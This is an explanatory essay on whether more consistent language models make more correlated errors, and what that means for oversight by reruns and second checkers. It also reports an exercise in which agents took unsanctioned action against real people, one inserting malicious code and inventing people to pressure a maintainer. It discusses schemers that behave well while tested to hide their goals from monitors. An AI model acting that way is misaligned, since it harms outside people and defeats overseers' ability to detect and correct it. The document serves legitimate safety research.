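# Do more internally consistent AI models fail in more correlated ways?

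## What consistency and correlated failure mean

Internal consistency is how far an AI model agrees with itself. Correlated failure means that failures happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Developers generally want consistent models, while anyone who relies on a backup check wants failures that don't coincide, and these goals may conflict. Suppose a bookkeeper makes random slips. Going through the accounts again will find most of them. But if the bookkeeper has misread a tax rule, every return that involves the rule will be wrong, and going through the returns again won't help, even though there may be no other mistakes. The question is whether a model's remaining mistakes become more like the misread rule as the model becomes more consistent.

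A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It builds an answer by adding one token at a time and repeating the calculation on the longer text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, then adjust them further using examples and scored answers. People usually call a model an agent when it works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

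Repeat runs differ because the program normally picks each token at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely one, so every run should give the same text, but often it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because servers handle many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order.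 Once the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. A fully deterministic model is therefore possible, though it runs more slowly.

Oversight of a model is any arrangement for catching its failures before they do harm. The checker can be a person, an automatic test or, increasingly, another language model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models now grade test results, filter training data, supply the scores that other models learn from, and monitor systems in use. A checker helps only if it gets a case right when the model it is checking gets it wrong. If both make the same mistake, they agree and nobody looks further.

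### Four kinds of internal consistency

A model has sampling consistency if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. A model that solves a programming problem in five out of five attempts is consistent in this sense, and so is one that writes the same broken program five times.

A model has framing consistency if it gives the same answer when the wording changes or irrelevant cues appear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", and scores this weakness separately from variation between repeat runs. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards whatever the user seems to believe, in the same class. Each sycophantic reply may look reasonable by itself, so the fault shows only when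 someone compares replies to users with different opinions.

A model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model lacks logical consistency if it accepts both that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports contradictions in tasks as simple as comparing points on a line or working out how people in a family tree are related. The smaller models contradicted themselves often, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, among the strongest models of the time, sometimes did.

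Dispositional consistency means showing the same goals or traits in different situations. A coding agent that stays within its permissions both in a test environment and on a customer's live system is consistent in this sense, and so is one that oversteps its permissions in both places.

Pres and colleagues offer a template that fits most of these kinds of consistency. Given a relation R between prompts and a relation S between answers, a model is consistent if S holds between its answers whenever R holds between the prompts. For sampling consistency, R is "the same prompt" and S is "the same answer". For framing consistency, R becomes "the same question reworded, or asked by a user with a different opinion". For logical consistency, both R and S can be "contradicts". Dispositional consistency is harder to fit, because someone must first decide which actions in two quite different situations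 express the same trait.

The template does not test whether a model's statements are true. In one example from *Position*, a model that has learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, so a model could pass this consistency test by reasoning from a false belief. Pres and colleagues want developers to optimise consistency together with an ordinary objective that scores answers as right or wrong, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly consistent across repeat runs and rewordings.

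Evidence about one kind of consistency is weak evidence about another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) covers consistency across small edits to multiple-choice questions, between a model's reasoning and its conclusion, and in how a model organises related concepts. It warns that a model can be highly consistent in one of these ways and unstable in another.

### Running the same context again

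A context is a distinct situation or task, and q(x) is the chance that a model fails in context x on a single run. The model's overall failure rate, p, is the average of q(x) over all contexts, weighted by how often the model is run in each.

Now run the model twice on the same context. Once x is fixed, the two runs are separate lotteries, so both fail with chance q(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of q(x)² over contexts. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

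joint failure rate = p² + Var(q).

Independent failures would coincide at the rate p². The extra term Var(q), the spread of the failure chance from one context to another, is the covariance of the two failures. Dividing it by p(1−p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome, puts it on a scale where 0 is independence and 1 is complete overlap:

error correlation between runs = Var(q) / (p(1−p)).

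Take three models that each fail on 10% of single runs.

| How failure is spread over contexts | Both of two runs fail | All of ten runs fail | Error correlation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 everywhere | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 0.64 |
| q = 0.5 on a fifth of contexts, 0 elsewhere | 5% | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| q = 1 on a tenth of contexts, 0 elsewhere | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1.00 |

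Rerunning the model and comparing the results will catch nearly every failure if q = 0.1 in every context, but none if q = 1 in a tenth of contexts.

The last column is the score that Rabanser and colleagues use for repeat-run consistency, the average of (2q−1)² over tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task with even odds scores 0. The average equals 1 − 4p(1−p)(1−ρ), where p is the overall failure rate and ρ is the error correlation between runs. If the failure rate stays fixed, the consistency score rises exactly when the error correlation does. But the score also depends on the failure rate. A model with q = 0.01 on every task scores 0.96 with no error correlation, because it rarely fails. A rising consistency score is therefore evidence of more correlated errors only if the failure rate is also known.

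Eckhardt and Lee derived the variance result for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Their q(x) was the proportion of a population of programmers whose program would fail on input x. They proved that the versions fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input, even when the failure rate is low.

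Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin lands tails with chance 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't influence each other, so the increase comes entirely from the shared condition, just as a shared hard question makes two runs of a model more likely to fail together. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same formula for repeated answers from one language model and use it to calculate how many independent samples a large number of repeats is equivalent to.

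Measured correlations between runs are well above 0. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically judged programming exercises, and ran each prompt five times. The median correlation between runs was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Bay and Yearick computed values from 0.41 to 0.61 for older Llama 3 models on mathematics problems. These correlations depend on the test as much as on the model. A collection of very easy and very hard problems makes q vary a lot for any model, and the low temperature in the LeetCode experiment (0.3) makes runs differ less.

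In this arithmetic, any wrong answer counts as a failure, whether or not the runs give the same one. A person comparing two runs will notice if they give different wrong answers, but a repeated error, the same wrong answer on most or all runs, leaves no disagreement to notice. Bay and Yearick therefore treat the correlation of correctness and the concentration of answers as separate quantities.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent once the context is fixed. This looks safe for ordinary question answering. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems, the correlation left over after allowing for the problem was about 0.0007. The assumption can fail for agents that act on the outside world, because one run can affect later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking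 exercise 122 times in July 2026 with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public, which later agents found and used. The rate of 10 in 122 is not a q(x) in any case, because the runs covered seven models and two test networks. Nine of the ten involved a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs.

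### From one context to another

Suppose a model fails in one context. Is it now more likely to fail in a different one?

The question has no clear meaning for a single fixed model. If the model is deterministic, it either fails in a given context or does not, and chance plays no part. Random sampling adds chance but no correlation, because each run is independent. The model then fails in both contexts x and y with probability q(x)q(y), the product of its failure probabilities in each. A correlation requires something that varies and affects both contexts at once. This can be the choice of model from a population, such as all the models that one training recipe could have produced from different random starting points, the successive versions of a product, or the models of rival companies. It can also be an evaluator's uncertainty about which of several possible models is being tested.

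What is true of a population of programs may not be true of a particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independence would predict, even though the population they come from fails independently. One pair is too little evidence to conclude otherwise about the population. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they define error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. They rerun one fixed model, whereas the classical statistics of prediction error deals with variation between separately trained versions of a model.

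With a population in hand, the mathematics takes a familiar form. Let p_m be the overall failure rate of member m, and p the average over members. Pick a member at random and test it on two contexts chosen at random from a large set. It fails on both with chance p² + Var(p_m), so

error correlation across contexts = Var(p_m) / (p(1−p)).

The repeat-run formula uses the variance between contexts. This one uses the variance between models.

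Suppose we run the same training recipe 100 times, and each run produces a deterministic model. In a scattered world, each model has a 10% chance of failing on each context, independently of other contexts and other models. Each model then fails on about a tenth of contexts, and the set of failures differs between models. In an all-or-nothing world, 10 of the models fail on every context and the other 90 never fail. If an evaluator picks one model at random and tests it on a single context, the chance of failure is 10% in either world.

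If the model fails in one context, the evaluator's estimate of its chance of failing in any other stays at 10% in the scattered world, because failures there are independent. In the all-or-nothing world, the model must be one of the bad 10, so the estimate rises to 100%. A pass would lower the estimate to 0% in the all-or-nothing world and leave it at 10% in the scattered world. Testing 20 contexts would find at least one failure in about 88% of the scattered models but in only 10% of the all-or-nothing models, because the rest never fail.

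The evaluator could not tell the two worlds apart by rerunning prompts, because every model in both gives the same answer each time. Over the whole population, the error correlation between runs is 1 in both worlds. The error correlation across contexts is 0 in the scattered world and 1 in the all-or-nothing world. Sampling consistency necessarily makes errors repeat when a prompt is rerun, but it does not by itself correlate errors across contexts.

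Real evaluators do not know which world they are in, and the truth is usually somewhere between the two. An evaluator who gives the two worlds even odds should raise their estimate of the chance of failure in another context from 10% to 55% after one failure, and to about 92% after a second failure in a different context. Almost all of that increase depends on the assumption about how correlated failures are, which a single test result cannot establish. AISI faced this difficulty after its hacking exercise, when it said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour would be in other contexts.

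The other kinds of consistency link a model's answers across prompts. Under perfect framing consistency, a model that gets one wording of a question wrong gets every wording wrong. Logical consistency links related claims. Take the claims that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts exactly one of them judges both correctly or both incorrectly. Dispositional consistency covers the widest range of prompts because, by definition, it concerns different situations, and the all-or-nothing world is an extreme case of it. Only experiments can show whether training that improves one kind of consistency also improves the others.

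### Two different checks

Oversight usually pairs a model with something other than a second run of itself, and the two will seldom have the same failure rate. If they fail at rates p₁ and p₂ with error correlation ρ, then

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation, and for two runs of one model it reduces to p² + Var(q). Gorbett and colleagues apply it to pairs of models that judge the same claims, where a joint failure means that both models accept a false claim.

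If two checks fail on 10% and 5% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.5% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 2.5% of cases, five times as many. This joint failure rate cannot exceed 5%, the rate of the better check, and it reaches 5% when the weaker check fails on every case where the better one fails. The correlation is then only about 0.69, because checks with different failure rates cannot fail on exactly the same cases.

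A less correlated check is also not worth using if it fails too often. Replacing the 5% check with an independent one that fails 25% of the time still gives a joint failure rate of 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues observe that a more diverse overseer may make enough additional errors to cancel the benefit of its independence.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same relation to software that one model builds and another inspects. A flaw gets through when the builder makes it and the inspector misses it, so the escape rate is the average rate of making flaws times the average rate of missing them, plus the covariance between the two rates across the situations that come up. Independence is therefore a property of the pair, and the same inspector may be independent of one builder but strongly correlated with another. A human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming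 a view loses some independence. Having separate companies build and inspect the software does not help if both license the same model.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether programs written by coding agents fail independently. It ran 48 versions of a program, written by various combinations of agent, model and programming language, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, a correlation between programs on the same inputs. It does not show whether any one agent's failures carry over from one task to another.

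Overlap can also be total by construction, with no statistics involved. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue project that checked its results by two routes. Both imported the same table of constants, so no input could have made them disagree about what a satellite's status code meant. The researchers found the errors on a second pass over the data, which they made because the results felt thin. The checks that exposed the errors used the source's own documentation, including the page where the catalogue defines every status value.

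## Whether errors repeat when a model is asked again

Two groups have measured how much a model's errors repeat from run to run, and their results seem to conflict. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasons, the more its errors vary between runs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that as models grow, errors that vary between runs become rarer, while errors that repeat on every run do not. Both studies concern sampling consistency and the correlation between runs of one prompt, and don't track whether a failure in one context recurs in another.

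### Splitting error into bias and variance

The first study grew out of the "hot mess theory", which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in a blog post. The theory is that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, so a very capable AI system might more often undermine its own efforts. Most arguments about dangerous AI instead concern a very capable system that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, five ranked these by intelligence, and six ranked them by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked high on intelligence tended to rank low on coherence.

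Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinion with a measurement. They put the same question to a model many times and average the answers. Bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the scatter of single answers around the average. In squared distances, the two add up to the whole error:

error = bias² + variance.

Error incoherence is variance divided by error, with both summed over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, so every error repeats, and it approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between its answers to the same question.

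One version of the measure, the Brier score, represents an answer to a multiple-choice question as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A on 90% of runs, B on 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D equally often, never A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

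A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9, because its rare errors are almost entirely scatter. A model that spreads its answers over B, C and D scores only 0.33, even though its runs disagree with each other. Its score is low because its average answer is so far from the correct one, A. The paper's main results use a related measure based on logarithms of probabilities, and the trends were similar with every version tried.

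Programming tasks have only passes and failures, and there the measure has a simple meaning. If a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of a program's behaviour) fails with chance q, then bias² is q² and variance is q(1−q). Averaged over all tests, the error is the failure rate p, and the average of q² is the joint failure rate of two runs. Error incoherence is therefore 1 minus the joint failure rate divided by p, which is the chance that a second run passes where the first one failed. If ρ is the error correlation between runs,

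error incoherence = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

At a fixed failure rate, lower error incoherence means more correlated errors. But error incoherence also rises when a model fails less often, which makes the results on model size harder to interpret.

### Longer reasoning

The experiments used reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. All date from summer 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since overtaken them. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-Bench, in which an agent tries to fix reported problems in real software and unit tests check the result. The models also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

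Each question got at least 30 runs. On GPQA and MMLU, these were three runs with each of ten sets of example questions placed before the real one. The variance on those two tests therefore includes some sensitivity to the choice of examples as well as randomness in sampling.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. The curve was nearly the same for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger models got more questions right. On SWE-Bench, where length was measured in actions, o3-mini's error incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run.

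Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers also split runs of the same question at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-Bench. Accuracy barely differed between the halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

The pass-or-fail formula makes this finding stronger than it looks. If the error correlation stayed at 0.5 while the failure rate doubled from 30% to 60% on longer tasks, error incoherence would fall from 0.35 to 0.20. On SWE-Bench, models did worse on longer tasks but error incoherence rose, so the error correlation between runs must have dropped. The comparison within questions also suggests a drop, since the failure rate there hardly changed. For multiple-choice questions the formula is only approximate, because wrong answers can differ.

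A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts that longer runs are correlated with more varied answers but explains the correlation differently. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for more. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. The experiments cannot rule this out. Someone deciding whether to rerun a long job can use the correlation whichever explanation is right, but a forecast of how future models will fail depends on the cause.

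Errors were more scattered in runs where a model happened to reason for longer. Raising the reasoning budget, which developers can set, had a different effect: it raised accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model find and correct its mistakes. To test this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its working, but found no clear pattern. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a study of open-weight models, also links reasoning to more concentrated errors. The greater scatter in long runs therefore gives no reason to expect that switching reasoning on will scatter a model's errors.

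### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. In larger Qwen3 models, error incoherence was lower on the easy groups but higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

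Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, and this alone could raise error incoherence. If the failure rate falls from 60% to 30% while the error correlation stays at 0.5, error incoherence rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The rise in error incoherence on hard questions is therefore poor evidence that larger models make less correlated errors from run to run.

Another experiment gave a cleaner trend. The researchers trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. But these models ran at temperature 0, and the variation came from 4,096 different starting points. The experiment therefore measures how outcomes differ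 between contexts and cannot show whether an error repeats when someone reruns the same prompt.

Larger models do answer more consistently when correct answers are counted along with errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded questions. Larger size and long reasoning both improved accuracy and made answers more consistent across rewordings, although even the reasoning models often changed their answers. A model can become more consistent overall because it is right more often, while its remaining errors vary as much as before.

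### Averaging and voting

Combining several answers can also raise sampling consistency, without any training. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options within groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

Suppose bias² and variance each contribute 0.1 to a model's error. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01, so total error falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and error incoherence falls from 50% to 9%. The combined answers are more accurate and more consistent than single ones, and nearly all of the remaining error is systematic. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar split between error that depends on sampling and fixed error that depends on the model's ability.

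Majority voting can create repeated errors. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and picks the wrong option on 60% of runs for the first and 40% for the second. A majority vote among 15 runs is wrong about 79% of the time on the first question and 21% on the second. The average failure rate is 50% with or without voting, but the correlation between errors on repeated answers to the same question rises from 0.04 for single runs to 0.33 for votes. Hard questions are the most vulnerable because their most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna, in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

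Both methods are less useful for agents, because an agent cannot average ten attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues inferred from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

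In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". An incoherent agent in that sense works against itself, which the measure does not test. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely "incoherent" despite making hardly any errors, and a broken program that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A machine that completely dominated humanity could count as more incoherent than people. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, which the measure could record as incoherence however well the machine played.

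RobertM also disputed the paper's summary of its results on model size. He argued that in most of the experiments error incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew, and that for Gemma 3 on MMLU it fell in four of the five difficulty groups. In his view, small models in the bowl experiment miss the target because they lack the ability to reach it, so their failures are weak evidence about a capable model that aims at something else. He also thought the paper doesn't allow for a schemer, a model that behaves well under observation while it waits for a chance to pursue other goals.

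One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also listed two other senses of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

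Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had put together too hastily, but defended the paper. He said incoherence rose robustly with model size in two of three settings, and the result was mixed in the third. He concluded only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent, but he called the link between incoherence and task length extremely robust. He thought the model with tiny bias and larger variance would be much better to have, because any unintended goal it pursued would not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. He argued that a schemer fits the framework as a case of pure bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted.

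RobertM's argument about size is more convincing. Only the survey and the bowl experiment show a robust rise, and neither reruns a language model on the same prompt. Sohl-Dickstein's point about length still holds, since it is based on several models and kinds of task.

A test can only measure the bias a model shows during the test, which is a problem if the model is a schemer that conceals its goals. One commenter argued that a capable system with a wrong goal would know the best way to reach it and so would fail the same way each time, which makes scattered failures at least weak evidence against such a goal. RobertM replied that a schemer would look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as the test lasted. The commenter's argument seems right for goals that show up in the tested situations, but scattered failures give no information about goals that a model conceals.

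A model whose answers to the same question vary from run to run can also have a steady tendency across questions. For example, a model that picks the harmful option on 30% of runs in every context would have an error incoherence of 0.7. Whether that tendency amounts to a goal depends on the model's dispositional consistency, which rerunning prompts does not measure.

A model can get the same fact wrong on every run, so a mistake isn't necessarily variance. This weakens another commenter's argument that the finding on length is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, mistakes are variance, and the share of variance must therefore go up.

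The two sides also disagree about what to expect in future. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance builds up over many steps unless something corrects it, and that systems which reliably pursue one objective are a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems. RobertM answered that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers do not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, because every useful property takes work to instil. He added that companies work to reduce total error but put no comparable effort into whether the remaining error is bias or variance. It is still an open question whether training makes models reliable at pursuing a goal sooner than it gives them the right goal.

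### Errors that come back every time

Tan and colleagues classify individual wrong answers by whether they repeat. They take a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it is wrong, draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 have the same meaning, they call the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. This test is strict enough to class many errors that nearly always repeat as inconsistent. For example, an answer that comes up on 95% of runs has only a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

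Tan and colleagues applied the test to nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). They used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. They do not know the cause, but suggest two possible ones: common misconceptions in the training data, or biases that developers introduce in later training.

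Repeated errors can depend on very specific inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gave models school mathematics problems built from templates with changing numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made an unjustified unit conversion whenever one template had "1" for the cups of water. In another template, gpt-oss-20b got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Both errors recurred across repeated runs with those values.

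Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover four models on both sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
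| Compare the meanings of ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Use the probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Train a classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Add a classifier on a second model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Comparing samples did worse than guessing in most of these tests because repeated errors, by definition, hardly vary, while some correct answers do. This makes the errors look more trustworthy than the correct answers. The classifier on internal activity did better, but it also lost accuracy.

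The second model in the table reads the first model's answer, and another classifier checks the second model's internal activity for signs of error. Tan and colleagues tried this because repeated errors seemed to differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. That overlap is low, but it doesn't measure error correlation, which also depends on how often Llama makes repeated errors overall. If Llama made them on 3% of all questions, for example, an overlap of 9.6% would be about three times what independence predicts.

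### How both findings can hold

Tan and colleagues count errors, while Hägele and colleagues measure a share. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors per 100 questions, 10 of them repeated, and a larger model makes 20, also with 10 repeated. The number of repeated errors is the same, but their share of all errors doubles from 25% to 50%. Rerunning every question and looking for disagreement would miss 10 errors with either model, but any given error by the larger model is twice as likely to be one that rerunning cannot catch.

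The two studies agree on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence on these questions fell as models grew, as it would if a growing share of errors repeated. SciQ and TriviaQA mostly test recall and need little reasoning, so they probably resemble the easier MMLU questions. The apparent conflict is over hard questions that need long chains of reasoning, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

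Hard questions may behave differently because models learn to solve them gradually. A small model might fail a hard problem on 90% of runs and a larger one on 50%. The chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure then rises from 10% to 50%, so the error repeats less consistently before it disappears. A model is more likely to get a fact either consistently right or consistently wrong. This explanation fits both sets of results, but testing it would require tracking individual questions from small models to large ones.

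The two methods also cover different errors. Tan and colleagues consider only questions that the model gets wrong at temperature 0. If a model got each question wrong in 10% of runs, its temperature-0 answers would probably all be right, so their method would record no errors, but its error incoherence would be 0.9.

The number of repeated errors matters more than their share of all errors for judging whether consistency makes failures more correlated. On factual questions, larger models became more consistent mainly because they made fewer scattered errors. The number of repeated errors stayed level, so there is little sign that scattered errors turned into repeated ones. But some could have, if larger models also fixed other repeated errors.

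### Several failures in one task

The hot mess experiments did not measure whether errors within a single attempt occur together. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. Its benchmark has 600 tasks in which an agent uses a computer while other agents give it false or outdated information, for example that a broken system is healthy. Each task typically has five checks, and the agent passes only if it meets every required check. The results cover different checks on the same attempt, so they do not show whether a second attempt at the task would fail the same checks.

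The researchers took the chance that a second check fails once one has failed, and divided it by the chance expected if failures were independent. They call this ratio the co-failure lift. On short tasks, which a reference solution completes in nine steps or fewer, the lift ranged from 1.08 to 2.26 and was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models. On tasks of 12 steps or more it was between 0.99 and 1.06. (For GPT-6 Astra the paper gives both 1.01 and 0.92.)

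Lai and colleagues conclude that an early mistake causes others on short tasks, while mistakes accumulate one by one on long tasks. But the lift does not show which failure came first, and a shared obstacle would produce the same clustering. In 346 of the tasks, for example, the decisive fact appears only in an image, and an agent that never opens the image will probably fail several checks at once. Failures were more scattered on longer tasks, as in the hot mess experiments, but here the scatter is between parts of one attempt, whereas in those experiments it was between attempts.

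An agent that fails a given share of checks completes more tasks when those failures cluster in fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 63% of the checks and passed 25.2% of the tasks. It would have passed 10.8% if its failures had been independent.

Over the whole benchmark, the lift was highest for Claude Opus 5, at 1.49, and lowest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 1.05. The lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the failure rate, so a model that fails most of its checks has little room to score high. Better models can therefore have higher lifts even if their failures are no more correlated. If we assume for simplicity that all checks are equally hard and convert the lifts into error correlations, most of the apparent link between better performance and correlated failure disappears. The correlation is about 0.29 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.24 for GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the benchmark. It is also about 0.29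 for GLM-5.2, which passed only 14.7% of the tasks.

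## How training turns scattered errors into repeated ones

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then refine its answers (post-training), often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some also use consistency training, which rewards a model when its answers agree with each other, without checking whether they are correct.

Any of these stages can raise the share of errors that repeat just by removing scattered ones. Greater size had this effect in the models that Tan and colleagues compared. Scattered errors have become repeated ones only if a model now always fails questions it used to get right on some attempts.

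### Errors in the pretraining text

Text from the internet often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Krestnikov (2026) tested which answer a model comes to prefer in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

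Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all the wrong solutions).

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The largest of the main models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0% when the errors were random, a modest preference for the truth. It scored 48.8% when the errors followed a false rule, which shows no preference. That score is slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get a little more probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case, although their scores on this measure tend to be too low.

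Researchers more often compare the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, which makes the preference look much bigger. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong ones. The correct solution then has a probability of 50%, against 5% for each wrong one, although the model has only copied the frequencies. In such comparisons, the 86-million-parameter model picked the correct solution 87.4% of the time. After correcting for this effect and for length, Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of his paper, including the claim that models of every size prefer the truth.

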